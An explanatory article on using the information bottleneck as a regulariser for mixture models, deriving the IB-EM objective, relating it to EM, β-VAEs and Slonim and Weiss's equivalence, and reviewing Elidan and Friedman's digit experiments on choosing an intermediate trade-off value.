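# The information bottleneck as a regulariser: why an intermediate trade-off value can predict held-out data better than maximum likelihood

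## Hidden-variable models, overfitting and the information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for compressing one variable while keeping its information about another. It can also serve as a regulariser, a term added to a fitting objective to keep a model from following its training data too closely. Models with hidden variables are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that give the training data the highest probability. The information bottleneck adds a compression term to this objective, and the trade-off parameter γ sets the balance, from total compression at γ = 0 to maximum likelihood at γ = 1. In some experiments, a value in between gives the best predictions on new data.

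### A mixture model of digit images

A hidden variable is part of a model but is never observed in the data. For example, Bishop's textbook chapter *Mixture Models and EM* (2006) takes 600 small images of handwritten 2s, 3s and 4s, converts each pixel to either on or off, and fits a model with three clusters to the unlabelled images. The hidden variable T is the cluster an image belongs to, and the observed attributes X are its pixels.

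The model describes how an image might arise. First draw a cluster t with probability P(t). Then draw each pixel separately, using that cluster's own probability that the pixel is on. These pixel probabilities make up the decoder, P(X|T), and for each cluster they look like a blurred template of a digit. Since the pixels are independent once the cluster is fixed, their probabilities multiply, and the probability of a whole image is a weighted sum over clusters:

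P(x) = Σₜ P(t) Πᵢ P(xᵢ|t)

Pixels that are independent within each cluster can still be correlated overall. Suppose there are two equally common clusters and two pixels, and each pixel is on with probability 0.9 in the first cluster and 0.1 in the second. Each pixel is on in half of all images, so if the two were independent overall, both would be on in 25% of images. In the mixture, both are on in 41% (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01).

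The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability they give to the training data. With M training images, x[1] to x[M], its logarithm is

Σₘ log P(x[m]) = Σₘ log Σₜ P(t) P(x[m]|t)

The clusters are hidden, so the log-likelihood has a sum over clusters inside the logarithm, and no closed formula gives its maximum. If the clusters were known, maximising it would only require counting the share of images in each cluster and, within each cluster, the share of images in which each pixel is on.

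EM (expectation maximisation) is the standard way round this. It alternates between guessing the clusters and counting. In the E step the algorithm holds the parameters fixed and uses Bayes' theorem to compute the probability that image m came from each cluster:

Q(t|m) = P(t) P(x[m]|t) / Σₛ P(s) P(x[m]|s), with s running over all the clusters

The index m is the image's instance identity, written Y when treated as a variable, and the full set of these probabilities is the assignment distribution Q(T|Y). In the M step the algorithm holds the assignments fixed and counts, with each image contributing a fraction of itself to each cluster:

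P(t) = (1/M) Σₘ Q(t|m)

P(xᵢ = 1|t) = Σₘ Q(t|m) xᵢ[m] / Σₘ Q(t|m)

In the two-pixel example, an image with both pixels on goes to the first cluster with probability 0.405/0.41, or about 0.99, while an image with only one pixel on is split evenly between the clusters. The odds multiply across pixels, so an image with hundreds of pixels is usually assigned almost wholly to one cluster.

Bishop started from random templates, and ten rounds of EM found three clusters matching the three digits. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but EM reaches only a local maximum, and which one depends on where it starts. Elidan and Friedman (2005), in *Learning Hidden Variable Networks*, ran EM from 50 random starting points on each of their models and got a wide range of likelihoods on both training and test data.

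### Overfitting

Nothing so far limits the number of clusters. Smyth (1998), in *Model selection for probabilistic clustering using cross-validated likelihood*, concluded that we cannot use training likelihood to choose this number, because the maximum likelihood never falls as the number grows.

At the extreme, the model has 600 clusters, one for each training image. Each cluster has weight 1/600 and a template that copies its image, with every pixel probability 0 or 1, so the model is just a list of the training images. If no two images are identical, each has probability 1/600, a log-likelihood of about −6.4 in natural logarithms, and no distribution can give the training set a higher total log-likelihood. But a new 3 that differs from every training image by even one pixel has probability zero, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity.

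Elidan and Friedman use this limit to motivate their method. They point out that if T has as many states as there are training examples, a model can assign each example its own state and predict the training data perfectly without generalising at all. They therefore make the model discard some of the detail that identifies individual examples, although it then fits those examples less well.

Maximum likelihood causes less trouble with binary pixels, because no image can have a probability above 1, so the likelihood is bounded. The likelihood of a mixture of Gaussians, the usual choice for continuous measurements, goes to infinity if one cluster is centred on a single data point and shrinks towards zero width while another covers the remaining points. *Mixture Models and EM* therefore recommends looking for a well-behaved local maximum rather than the highest likelihood, for instance by resetting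 any cluster that starts to collapse.

Overfitting is the general name for a fit that follows accidents of the training sample. It does not take 600 clusters. If a cluster holds eight images and one corner pixel happens to be off in all eight, maximum likelihood sets that pixel's probability to exactly zero, and no new image with the pixel on can belong to the cluster. (Dirichlet priors, which add imaginary counts, are one standard cure.)

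### Scoring a model on data it has not seen

Overfitting shows up when the score comes from examples that played no part in the fitting. The held-out log-likelihood is the average log-probability that the fitted model gives to N such examples:

(1/N) Σₙ log P(x[n])

Higher is better. Elidan and Friedman report it for a larger set of digits from the US Postal Service, with 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images, each of 256 pixels in ten shades of grey. They fitted the same kind of mixture with EM and listed the best score among the 50 runs:

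| Clusters | Best training score per image | Best test score per image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −428.67 | −439.03 | 10.36 |
| 10 | −411.72 | −425.36 | 13.64 |

The best training and test scores may come from different runs, so the gaps between them are only approximate. Ten clusters predicted new images better than five, so five were too few. The gap was also wider with ten clusters, so part of the improvement on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

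When there is too little data to set aside a large test set, the analyst can use cross-validation: split the data in two, fit the model on one part, score it on the other, then repeat with different splits and average the scores. A common version divides the data into ten blocks and uses each block once as the test set. Smyth found this version often unreliable for choosing the number of clusters and preferred to split the data randomly in half, repeating this 20 to 50 times.

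Smyth applied the procedure to daily maps of the atmosphere over the Northern Hemisphere from 44 winters. Meteorologists had long disagreed about how many recurring patterns the maps contain. Smyth summarised each map by two numbers and tried between one and 15 clusters, and three clusters clearly predicted best. With more than about six numbers per map, the same procedure favoured a single cluster. The number of clusters that predicts best therefore depends on how many the data can support as well as on how many patterns really exist. Cross-validation can also choose other settings, including the strength of a penalty.

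### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The bottleneck needs three quantities from information theory. With logarithms to base 2, all of them come out in bits.

Entropy measures uncertainty:

H(T) = −Σₜ P(t) log P(t)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution R lies from a reference distribution P:

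D(P||R) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x)/R(x)]

The divergence of a model from the true source of the data is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair and the model gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.74 bits. If the coin has that bias and the model treats it as fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits, so the order matters. The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, which is how the 600-cluster model failed. Smyth showed that the held-out score estimates this divergence. On average, the negative held-out log-likelihood equals the divergence plus a constant that is the same for every model.

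Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the cluster and the instance identity it is

I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y)

where H(T|Y) is the average entropy of the assignments, the uncertainty about the cluster that remains once one knows which image it is. Take four training images and two clusters. If each cluster holds two images with certainty, I(T;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the same images lean only 90 to 10 towards their clusters, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and if every image is split evenly it is zero. Three clusters can never carry more than log 3, about 1.6 bits. In the 600-cluster model I(T;Y) reaches log 600, about 9.2 bits, and the cluster identifies the training image completely.

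These quantities also explain why EM works. Neal and Hinton, in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, showed that both of its steps maximise a single function. Averaged over the training images, with expectations under Q, it is

F = E[log P(X,T)] + H(T|Y)

The same function F equals the average log-likelihood minus the average divergence between the assignments Q(T|m) and the exact cluster probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives under the current parameters. The E step brings that divergence to zero, which makes F equal to the log-likelihood. The M step then changes the parameters to raise F. Since the log-likelihood is never below F, it rises by at least as much.

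### The original information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from a different problem, which was how to define the relevant information in a signal. A transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than the sound and keeps the words, but it discards information that would help identify the speaker. The older theory of lossy compression requires the user to specify how bad each kind of error is, and nobody knows how to do that for speech. Tishby and colleagues instead asked the user to name a second variable, such as the transcript or the speaker's identity, and defined relevant information as what the signal provides about that variable.

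Call the signal A and the relevant variable B. The method looks for a code T, computed from A alone and possibly at random, that minimises

I(T;A) − β I(T;B)

The first term is the number of bits the code keeps about the signal. The second measures how useful the code is, and the multiplier β sets how much weight that usefulness gets relative to the number of bits. At β = 0 the best code puts everything in one class. As β grows, finer distinctions become useful enough to justify the extra bits they require.

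Suppose A is one of four equally common words, *music*, *lyrics*, *election* and *parliament*, and B is the topic of the document it came from. The first two words occur only in documents about the arts and the other two only in documents about politics. A code that keeps all four words separate uses 2 bits and provides 1 bit of information about the topic, so the objective is 2 − β. Merging the words into two pairs by topic uses 1 bit and provides the same information, so the objective is 1 − β. With a single class, the objective is 0. The pairs therefore give a lower objective than the full vocabulary at every β, because distinguishing *music* from *lyrics* adds no information about the topic, and a lower objective than the single class when β exceeds 1.

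That threshold applies beyond the example. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, explain that a code made from A can never hold more information about B than about A, so for β up to 1 a single class is always an optimal solution. (β is therefore on a different scale from γ, which runs only from 0 to 1 and belongs to an objective that includes a fitted model.) Raising β above 1 traces a curve of the most information about B that a code can hold for each amount of information it holds about A. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) illustrates this limit for Gaussian variables.

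Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best code:

Q(t|a) = Q(t) exp[−β D(P(B|a) || P(B|t))] / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each value of the signal goes mostly to classes that make similar predictions about B, and a larger β makes the assignment sharper. The Kullback-Leibler divergence takes the place of the error measure that the user would otherwise have had to supply, and it comes out of the derivation without anyone assuming it. To compute the code, one updates the assignments, the class frequencies and the class predictions in turn until they agree, a procedure that looks a lot like EM.

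Tishby and colleagues had a different purpose, however. They assumed that the joint distribution of A and B was known, and they put the problem of getting a good enough sample of it "beyond the scope" of the paper. They also warned that their T was not a hidden variable in a model of the data. T summarised a known distribution, so there was no sample to overfit. Slonim and Weiss explain in *Maximum Likelihood and the Information Bottleneck* that the bottleneck makes no assumption about how the data arose but takes their distribution as known exactly, while maximum likelihood assumes a particular model and has only a sample.

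Fitting a mixture to a sample of 600 digits by maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of those training images and the model, as Slonim and Weiss note. The held-out score depends on the divergence between the source that produced the images and the model, and the 600-cluster model shows how much the two divergences can differ. That model is an extreme case, and a mixture with three or ten clusters cannot memorise its training set. Why might stopping short of maximum likelihood still predict better with so few clusters?

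## One objective from total compression to maximum likelihood

Stopping short of maximum likelihood requires a rule for where to stop. Elidan and Friedman get one by applying the original information bottleneck to new variables. They compress the instance identity Y while preserving information about the observed attributes X. A good cluster assignment for an image then reveals a lot about its pixels but little about which image it is. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes the same aim for points in space, which is to keep information about a data point's location while reducing information about its identity.

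### Adding a model to the bottleneck

Changing the variables is not enough, because in a training set the identity fixes the attributes completely. In *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering*, Strouse and Schwab (2017) explain that the bottleneck groups examples by the divergence between their predictions. When each example predicts exactly one location, that divergence is infinite for any two different examples, even if they almost coincide, so each example ends up in its own cluster. They avoid this by replacing every point with a small Gaussian cloud, so that neighbours overlap.

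Elidan and Friedman use a model instead. In the digit mixture, the decoder P(X|T) can describe a cluster only by a template of independent pixels, so two images are similar if one template fits both. To combine this model with the bottleneck, they use the version for several variables in *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues, 2013). This version involves two joint distributions over Y, T and X.

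The distribution Q describes the training data and their assignments. It picks one of the M images at random, assigns it to a cluster using Q(T|Y), and reads off its pixels. The distribution P describes the model, in which the cluster generates the pixels and, separately, the identity:

P(Y,T,X) = P(Y|T) P(X,T)

The objective, which one minimises over both the assignments and the model, is

I(T;Y) + γ D(Q(Y,T,X) || P(Y,T,X))

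To simplify the divergence, write Q as Q(Y|T) Q(T) Q(X|Y). The logarithm of Q/P then splits into a sum:

D(Q||P) = E[log Q(Y|T) − log P(Y|T)] + E[log Q(X|Y)] + E[log Q(T)] − E[log P(X,T)]

All expectations are under Q. Setting P(Y|T) equal to Q(Y|T) makes the first bracket zero, its smallest possible value, and costs nothing, because P(Y|T) appears nowhere else. The term E[log Q(X|Y)] depends only on the data, so it is a constant. Dropping both leaves the IB-EM objective:

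L = I(T;Y) − γ (E[log P(X,T)] − E[log Q(T)])

### Maximum likelihood at γ = 1

At γ = 0, only the compression term is left. It reaches its minimum of zero when every image has the same assignment probabilities, so the cluster carries no information about the image.

The other end of the scale takes a short proof. EM maximises Neal and Hinton's function F = E[log P(X,T)] + H(T|Y). From the definition of mutual information,

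H(T|Y) = H(T) − I(T;Y) = −E[log Q(T)] − I(T;Y)

Putting this into F gives

F = E[log P(X,T)] − E[log Q(T)] − I(T;Y)

The bracket in L is therefore F + I(T;Y), and

L = I(T;Y) − γ (F + I(T;Y)) = (1−γ) I(T;Y) − γF

At γ = 1 the compression term drops out and L = −F, so minimising L is the same as maximising F and has the same solutions as EM. These include EM's poor local maxima, so setting γ = 1 does not guarantee the highest likelihood.

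For γ between 0 and 1, dividing by −γ shows that minimising L means maximising

F − [(1−γ)/γ] I(T;Y)

This is the EM objective with a penalty on the information the clusters contain about individual images. The penalty's weight is 1/9 at γ = 0.9, 1 at γ = 0.5 and 9 at γ = 0.1.

The trade is easier to see when the cluster weights P(t) are free parameters. The M step then sets P(t) equal to Q(t), the average assignment to cluster t, and the quantity to maximise becomes

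E[log P(X|T)] − (1/γ) I(T;Y)

With natural logarithms, information is measured in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). Each nat of information that the clusters carry about identity has to raise the average log-probability of the pixels by at least 1/γ nats. For example, sorting the images with certainty into two equally large clusters gives log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. At maximum likelihood (γ = 1), two clusters score better than one if their templates improve the fit by more than 0.69 nats per image. The improvement has to exceed 1.39 nats at γ = 0.5 and 6.9 nats at γ = 0.1.

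These amounts are small for images with hundreds of pixels. If each of the 7,291 postal digits has its own cluster, the templates fit perfectly, so E[log P(X|T)] is zero and I(T;Y) is log 7,291, or 8.9 nats. The objective to maximise is then −8.9/γ. The best of Elidan and Friedman's EM runs with ten clusters reached about −412 per image even without a penalty, so the model that memorises the training set has the better objective at every γ above about 0.02. Elidan and Friedman motivate the penalty with this kind of memorising, but on such data the small number of clusters prevents it, unless γ is tiny. In a model with ten clusters, the penalty mostly affects how sharply the images are divided among them.

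### The assignment update

IB-EM alternates between two steps, as EM does. The parameters of P appear only in E[log P(X,T)], so the M step is the same as in EM. The penalty affects the parameters only by changing the assignments.

For the E step, write L in terms of the assignments:

L = (1/M) Σ_y Σₜ Q(t|y) [log Q(t|y) − (1−γ) log Q(t) − γ log P(x[y],t)]

Then differentiate with respect to one assignment probability Q(t|y), remembering that Q(t) is itself an average of assignments. With a multiplier that keeps each image's probabilities summing to 1, the derivative is zero when

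log Q(t|y) = (1−γ) log Q(t) + γ log P(x[y],t) + constant

where the constant is the same for all clusters. Taking exponentials gives the update:

Q(t|y) = Q(t)^(1−γ) P(x[y],t)^γ / Z(y,γ)

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since Q(t) on the right depends on the assignments on the left, the algorithm repeats the calculation until the two are consistent. At γ = 1 the formula is Bayes' theorem, as in EM. At γ = 0 it gives every image the same probabilities, Q(t).

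If the cluster weights are free, P(x,t) equals Q(t) P(x|t), and the two powers of Q(t) combine:

Q(t|y) ∝ Q(t) P(x[y]|t)^γ

So γ weakens the evidence from the pixels and leaves the cluster's weight at full strength. (Tempered EM raises both to the power, which gives different assignments.)

Suppose there are two clusters with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and an image has probability 0.01 under the large cluster's template and 0.2 under the small one's. The likelihood ratio is 20 to 1 in favour of the small cluster, while the ratio of the weights is 9 to 1 in favour of the large one. At maximum likelihood, the odds are 20/9 in favour of the small cluster, so its share of the image is 0.69. At γ = 0.5, the likelihood ratio shrinks to √20, or about 4.5 to 1, so the odds fall to 4.5/9 and the small cluster's share falls to 0.33.

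| γ | Strength of the pixel evidence, 20^γ | Share of the image in the small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 9.5 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.69 |

Softer assignments pull the templates together. Each template is an average of the images, weighted by their assignments, so as a cluster takes a larger share of the other clusters' images, its template moves towards the average of the whole training set. Suppose a pixel is on in every image of one group and in none of a second group of equal size. If the assignments are certain, the pixel's probability is 1 in one template and 0 in the other. If each image is assigned 90% to its own cluster and 10% to the other, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. With a 70 to 30 split they are 0.7 and 0.3, and at γ = 0 both templates have the pooled value, 0.5.

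The same mechanism can remove the zero probabilities that small clusters produce. For example, a corner pixel might be off in all eight images of a cluster, out of 600 images in total. If each of the other 592 images is assigned to this cluster with a weight of 1%, and the pixel is on in a tenth of them, the cluster holds the equivalent of 13.9 images, with the pixel on in 0.59 of them. The pixel's probability of being on is then about 4% instead of zero. This works only if the template's probability for that pixel did not start at zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. IB-EM meets this condition by starting from the pooled average.

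### How clusters appear as γ rises

A model may have ten states for T, but near γ = 0 all ten have the same template and behave as one cluster. They separate as γ rises, and for Gaussian clusters we can calculate the values of γ at which this happens.

Let each example be a single number, and let the data have mean 0 and variance 4. The model has two equally weighted Gaussian clusters whose variance is fixed at 1. Place their means almost together, at ε and −ε. For an example at x, the update gives log-odds in favour of the first cluster of

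γ [(x+ε)² − (x−ε)²] / 2 = 2γεx

When ε is small, the probability of the first cluster is therefore about ½ + γεx/2. The M step averages the examples with these probabilities as weights. Since the average of x is 0 and the average of x² is 4, the new mean of the first cluster is

(4γε/2) / (1/2) = 4γε

Each round multiplies the distance between the clusters by 4γ. Below γ = 0.25 the distance shrinks and the clusters merge again, while above 0.25 it grows, so the clusters first split at γ = 0.25.

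In general it happens when γ equals the variance of a cluster divided by the variance of the data. With several measurements, the direction in which the data vary most determines the ratio. The ratio arises because a Gaussian curve of variance 1 raised to the power γ has the shape of a Gaussian curve of variance 1/γ. At γ = 0.25 the algorithm therefore assigns examples as if each cluster had variance 4, and one cluster that wide already covers the data.

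What happens after the split depends on the shape of the data. If half of the examples lie at −2 and half at 2, which again gives a variance of 4, the solutions are:

| γ | Cluster means | Probability that an example goes to the nearer cluster | I(T;Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | both 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1.32 and 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | −1.92 and 1.92 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 1 | −2.00 and 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

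Most of the change comes soon after the split. Elidan and Friedman's algorithm takes smaller steps in γ where I(T;Y) changes quickly. If more states are available, a cluster can split again once γ times the variance of its own examples exceeds 1.

A split is not evidence that the data contain separate groups. The calculation used only the variance, so a single bell-shaped cloud with variance 4 also splits at γ = 0.25.

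The original bottleneck keeps a single class for β up to 1, but IB-EM can form clusters below γ = 1 because it starts from a restricted model that fits badly. A single Gaussian of variance 1 describes data of variance 4 so poorly that one nat of information about instance identity can improve the fit by up to four nats.

### The β-weighted variational bound

The same objective turns up in work on neural networks, under another name. A variational autoencoder is a hidden-variable model in which T is usually a list of continuous numbers, one network (the encoder) computes Q(T|Y) from an example, and another network serves as the decoder. Training it maximises F, which this literature calls the variational lower bound because F never exceeds the log-likelihood. The usual way to write it is as fit minus divergence:

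F = E[log P(X|T)] − average over m of D(Q(T|m) || P(T))

Here P(T) is the model's distribution of the hidden variable before it is given an example. The β-VAE multiplies the divergence by a constant β, which is larger than 1 in the version that *IB-GAN* (2025) describes.

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, derived the β-weighted bound from compression. They set out to maximise I(T;X) − β I(T;Y), with Y again the identity of the example. Both quantities are hard to compute for a neural network, so they replaced the first with a lower bound that uses a decoder and the second with an upper bound that uses a chosen distribution P(T). The resulting objective has exactly the form of the β-VAE's, but they point out that its interpretation differs. A variational autoencoder starts from a model of the data and uses the encoder to approximate the model's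 hidden variable. Their derivation starts from the encoder, and P(T) only approximates the overall distribution of its codes.

The bound matches IB-EM under one condition. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO Surgery*, split the average divergence into two parts:

average D(Q(T|m) || P(T)) = I(T;Y) + D(Q(T) || P(T))

When the cluster weights are free, P(T) equals the average assignment Q(T), so the mismatch D(Q(T)||P(T)) is zero. The β-weighted bound is then E[log P(X|T)] − β I(T;Y), which is the IB-EM objective with β = 1/γ. Setting β = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and β = 2 corresponds to γ = 0.5.

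With a fixed P(T) the two objectives differ. IB-EM counts the mismatch once at every γ, while the β-weighted bound multiplies it by 1/γ along with everything else in the divergence. The assignments then differ as well:

IB-EM: Q(t|y) ∝ Q(t)^(1−γ) P(t)^γ P(x[y]|t)^γ

β-weighted bound: Q(t|y) ∝ P(t) P(x[y]|t)^γ

In the earlier example, the image has probability 0.01 under the large cluster and 0.2 under the small one. If P(T) is fixed at 0.5 for each cluster and the current average assignments are 0.9 and 0.1, then at γ = 0.5 IB-EM assigns 0.60 of the image to the small cluster, while the β-weighted bound assigns 0.82. As γ falls towards 0, IB-EM moves each assignment towards the current average, while the β-weighted bound moves it towards the fixed P(T). Alemi and colleagues used a fixed Gaussian in their experiments, so their penalty also controls the overall distribution of the codes.

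The match can also fail when a model has several hidden variables. One of Elidan and Friedman's digit models has 21 binary hidden variables, which gives about two million joint states per image. To keep the computation feasible, they use the mean-field approximation, which treats the hidden variables as independent given the image. They also replace I(T;Y) with the sum of the terms I(Tᵢ;Y).

That sum can be too large. Suppose two binary hidden variables are both 1 for half of the images and both 0 for the rest. Together they reveal 1 bit about an image's identity, but the sum counts that bit twice. The excess is the total correlation, which measures how far the hidden variables are from being independent across the whole data set. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) found a total-correlation term in the variational bound.

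Under mean field, IB-EM therefore adds an extra penalty on I(T;Y) plus the total correlation when γ is below 1. The extra penalty in the β-weighted bound is on I(T;Y) plus the mismatch with P(T). These two sums are equal if the model makes the hidden variables independent and fits their weights freely. They generally differ in a hierarchy such as the 21-variable model, where some hidden variables depend on others. At γ = 1 the extra penalty disappears, and IB-EM becomes ordinary mean-field EM.

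### Slonim and Weiss's equivalence

Slonim and Weiss had already connected the bottleneck to maximum likelihood for collections of documents. In their bottleneck problem the signal A is the document and the relevant variable B is the word. The corresponding mixture model gives each document a hidden topic t and draws its words independently from that topic's word distribution. For a document a with n(a) words, the E step of EM is

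Q(t|a) ∝ P(t) exp[−n(a) D(P(B|a) || P(B|t))]

where P(B|a) is the share of each word in the document. The original bottleneck has the same formula with β in place of n(a). Slonim and Weiss therefore translate one problem into the other by identifying the two sets of assignments, turning word counts into proportions, and letting the total number of words play the part of β, up to a constant factor.

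The translation is exact when all documents have the same length, so that the input distribution is uniform. If β is set to that length, EM and the bottleneck algorithm carry out the same calculation. The likelihood and the bottleneck objective then have the same stationary points, and the solution that maximises the likelihood minimises the bottleneck objective. When lengths differ, the two algorithms no longer match, because EM uses a separate exponent for each document while the bottleneck uses a single β. EM also counts all documents equally when it computes the topic weights, while the bottleneck counts longer documents more.

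These differences stop mattering when the sample is very large. As the number of words and β both go to infinity, both methods assign each document to its closest topic with certainty, and their stationary points coincide again. The number of words needed depends on how uneven the documents are.

Slonim and Weiss tried this on 500 newsgroup messages from ten discussion groups, once with all the words and once with about 5% of them. They ran each algorithm from 100 starting points per data set and tracked both objectives. Usually both objectives improved steadily whichever algorithm was running, though the two differed more on the small sample. Occasionally the bottleneck algorithm found a better likelihood than EM, or EM found a better bottleneck solution. The comparison covers only how well the methods fit the documents they were given, not how well they predict new ones.

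The equivalence helps to interpret γ. If each document is one training example of n words, raising P(x|t) to the power γ changes the exponent from n to γn, so IB-EM gives the same assignments as the bottleneck with β = γn. At γ = 0.5, a 200-word document influences its own assignment as much as a 100-word document with the same word proportions would at γ = 1. Maximum likelihood fixes the exponent at the actual number of words.

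### Conventions for β and γ

Papers differ on which term of the trade-off β multiplies. Alemi and colleagues put it on the compression term and warn in a footnote that other papers do the reverse. *How many clusters?* (Still and Bialek, 2004) puts a "temperature" on the compression term. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini, 2023) derives the β-VAE with β on the fit term.

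The difference is easy to miss and can reverse the meaning of a result. When Abdelaleem and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could recognise noisy digits from the β-VAE's codes, the best β was 32. In the usual β-VAE convention that is 1/32, or less compression than maximum likelihood applies. (It would be γ = 32, outside the range of IB-EM.)

The table expresses each convention in terms of γ, assuming a single hidden variable with free weights. For the original bottleneck, the decoder's fit replaces I(T;B).

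| Source | Trade-off parameter | Value in terms of γ | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elidan and Friedman | γ, on fit | γ | less compression |
| Tishby and colleagues | β, on relevant information | γ | less compression |
| Friedman and colleagues | β, on all the information in the model's network | γ/(1+γ) | less compression |
| Slonim and Weiss | β, on relevant information | γn, for documents of n words | less compression |
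| Abdelaleem and colleagues | β, on fit | γ | less compression |
| Alemi and colleagues | β, on compression | 1/γ | more compression |
| β-VAE, as in *IB-GAN* | β, on divergence from P(T) | 1/γ | more compression |
| Still and Bialek | temperature, on compression | 1/γ | more compression |

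## The case for compression: the IB-EM experiments

Maximum likelihood corresponds to γ = 1, where γ ranges from 0 to 1, but the objective does not guarantee that this value predicts new data best. In *The Information Bottleneck EM Algorithm*, Elidan and Friedman (2003) argued that the best value, γ*, is usually below 1. They based this on what generalising requires and on experiments with a few hundred handwritten digits.

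### Forgetting the training examples

The aim of fitting is to give high probability to new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. Elidan and Friedman conclude that a good model has to "forget" the particular training examples and keep the general form of their distribution, so the hidden variable should carry little information about instance identity, even if the model then fits the training data less well.

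On this view the penalty is already part of the definition of the learning problem. Elidan and Friedman accept that priors can reduce overfitting but point out that priors do not guarantee the best generalisation. The compression term does not guarantee it either, and the analyst still has to choose its strength.

Elidan and Friedman also wanted a practical way to choose the number of clusters, since analysts rarely know how many to use and trying every number is slow. Their idea was to give T many states and let the penalty determine how many of them behave differently. Because clusters separate only as γ rises, stopping early leaves fewer distinct ones.

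The argument has a gap, because I(T;Y) does not distinguish useful information from accidental detail. Suppose one clustering splits 320 images into 160 round digits and 160 straight ones, and another splits them equally by whether they have a stray speck of ink. Both carry 0.69 nats of information about an image's identity, so both incur the same penalty. Lowering γ removes the specks first only if they improve the training fit less than the shapes do, which is plausible for digits but has to be tested.

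### Following a solution up from γ = 0

Testing whether an intermediate γ predicts held-out data better than maximum likelihood requires a good solution at each value of γ. If the algorithm starts at a high γ from a random point, it usually ends in a poor local optimum, as EM does. IB-EM instead starts at γ = 0, where the solution is trivial, and follows that solution as γ rises. Starting with an easy problem and gradually turning it into the real one is called deterministic annealing.

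At a solution, the assignment update holds for every image and every cluster. In logarithms, this means that all the functions

G(t,y) = −log Q(t|y) + (1−γ) log Q(t) + γ log P(x[y],t) − log Z(y,γ)

are zero. With 320 images and 25 clusters there are 8,000 of these equations. There are 8,001 unknowns, namely the 8,000 assignment probabilities and γ itself, since the M step computes the model's parameters from the assignments. One more unknown than equations generally leaves a curve of solutions, and the algorithm moves along this curve in small steps:

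1. It estimates the direction of the curve. The exact calculation needs a matrix with 64 million entries, so Elidan and Friedman keep only the effect of each assignment probability on its own equation and the effect of γ. Each probability then changes at the rate dQ(t|y)/dγ = −(∂G/∂γ) / (∂G/∂Q(t|y)).
2. It sets the length of the step so that I(T;Y) should change by a fixed small amount, with upper and lower limits on the change in γ.
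3. It runs the E and M steps at the new γ until they settle on a solution.
4. It disturbs this solution slightly, solves again, and keeps the new solution if the objective is better.

The disturbance matters when clusters are about to split. If two templates are exactly equal, the update keeps them equal at every γ, even where separating them would improve the objective. In the Gaussian example, each round multiplied the distance between the clusters by 4γ, so a distance of zero would stay zero.

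Measuring steps by the change in I(T;Y) puts more of them where the clusters are forming. In the earlier example, with half the data at −2 and half at 2, an algorithm with steps of 0.1 bits would take eight or nine steps between γ = 0.25 and γ = 0.5, and one or two between 0.5 and 1.

In the 2005 journal version, Elidan and Friedman tried equal steps in γ, with as many as 1,000 values, on stock-price and digit data. Most runs ended no better than an average run of EM from a random start.

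### Choosing γ* by cross-validation

A single run produces a model at each value of γ it visits. Elidan and Friedman use these models to choose γ* by cross-validation, without using the test data. They split the training set into k parts, run the algorithm k times with a different part left out each time, and score every intermediate model on the part left out. They average the scores at each γ, take the value with the highest average as γ*, and then run the algorithm on the whole training set up to that value.

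The procedure needs k extra runs, however many values of γ it compares. Its scores are biased, as Elidan and Friedman acknowledge. One reason is that each model in the cross-validation is trained on fewer examples than the final one (288 images instead of 320 if k is 10). But the choice of γ* depends only on where the scores peak.

### The experiments with 320 digits

For the 2003 experiments, Elidan and Friedman took only 40 images of each digit from the US Postal Service collection. They used 320 of the 400 images for training and the other 80 for testing. The images again had 256 pixels in ten shades of grey.

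The first experiment used a three-level hierarchy, with a hidden variable for each quadrant of the image and another above these four. As γ increased along the path, the training score kept rising, while the test score rose at first and later fell. Cross-validation on the training images alone located the turning point well enough to choose γ*.

They label this plot as the hierarchy with binary hidden variables, but the label may be wrong. The test axis runs from −322 to −314, while their table gives that model a test score of −332.02 at γ = 1. The version with four states per variable scores −312.98, which is much closer to the plotted range. The plot shows the same overfitting either way, although they don't report how far the test score falls.

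They then tried a model with far too many parameters, a simple mixture with 25 clusters. Each cluster needs nine free probabilities for each of 256 pixels, which makes 57,600 across all clusters, plus 24 for the cluster weights. The 320 training images contain only 81,920 pixel values, and an average cluster has fewer than 13 images for estimating how often each of ten grey levels occurs at each pixel. The table compares this model, stopped at γ*, with the smaller mixtures run to γ = 1. Scores are log-likelihoods per image.

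| Clusters | Free parameters | Stopping point | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11,524 | γ = 1 | −297.42 | −319.48 |
| 10 | 23,049 | γ = 1 | −269.54 | −333.29 |
| 25 | 57,624 | γ* | not given | −315.78 |

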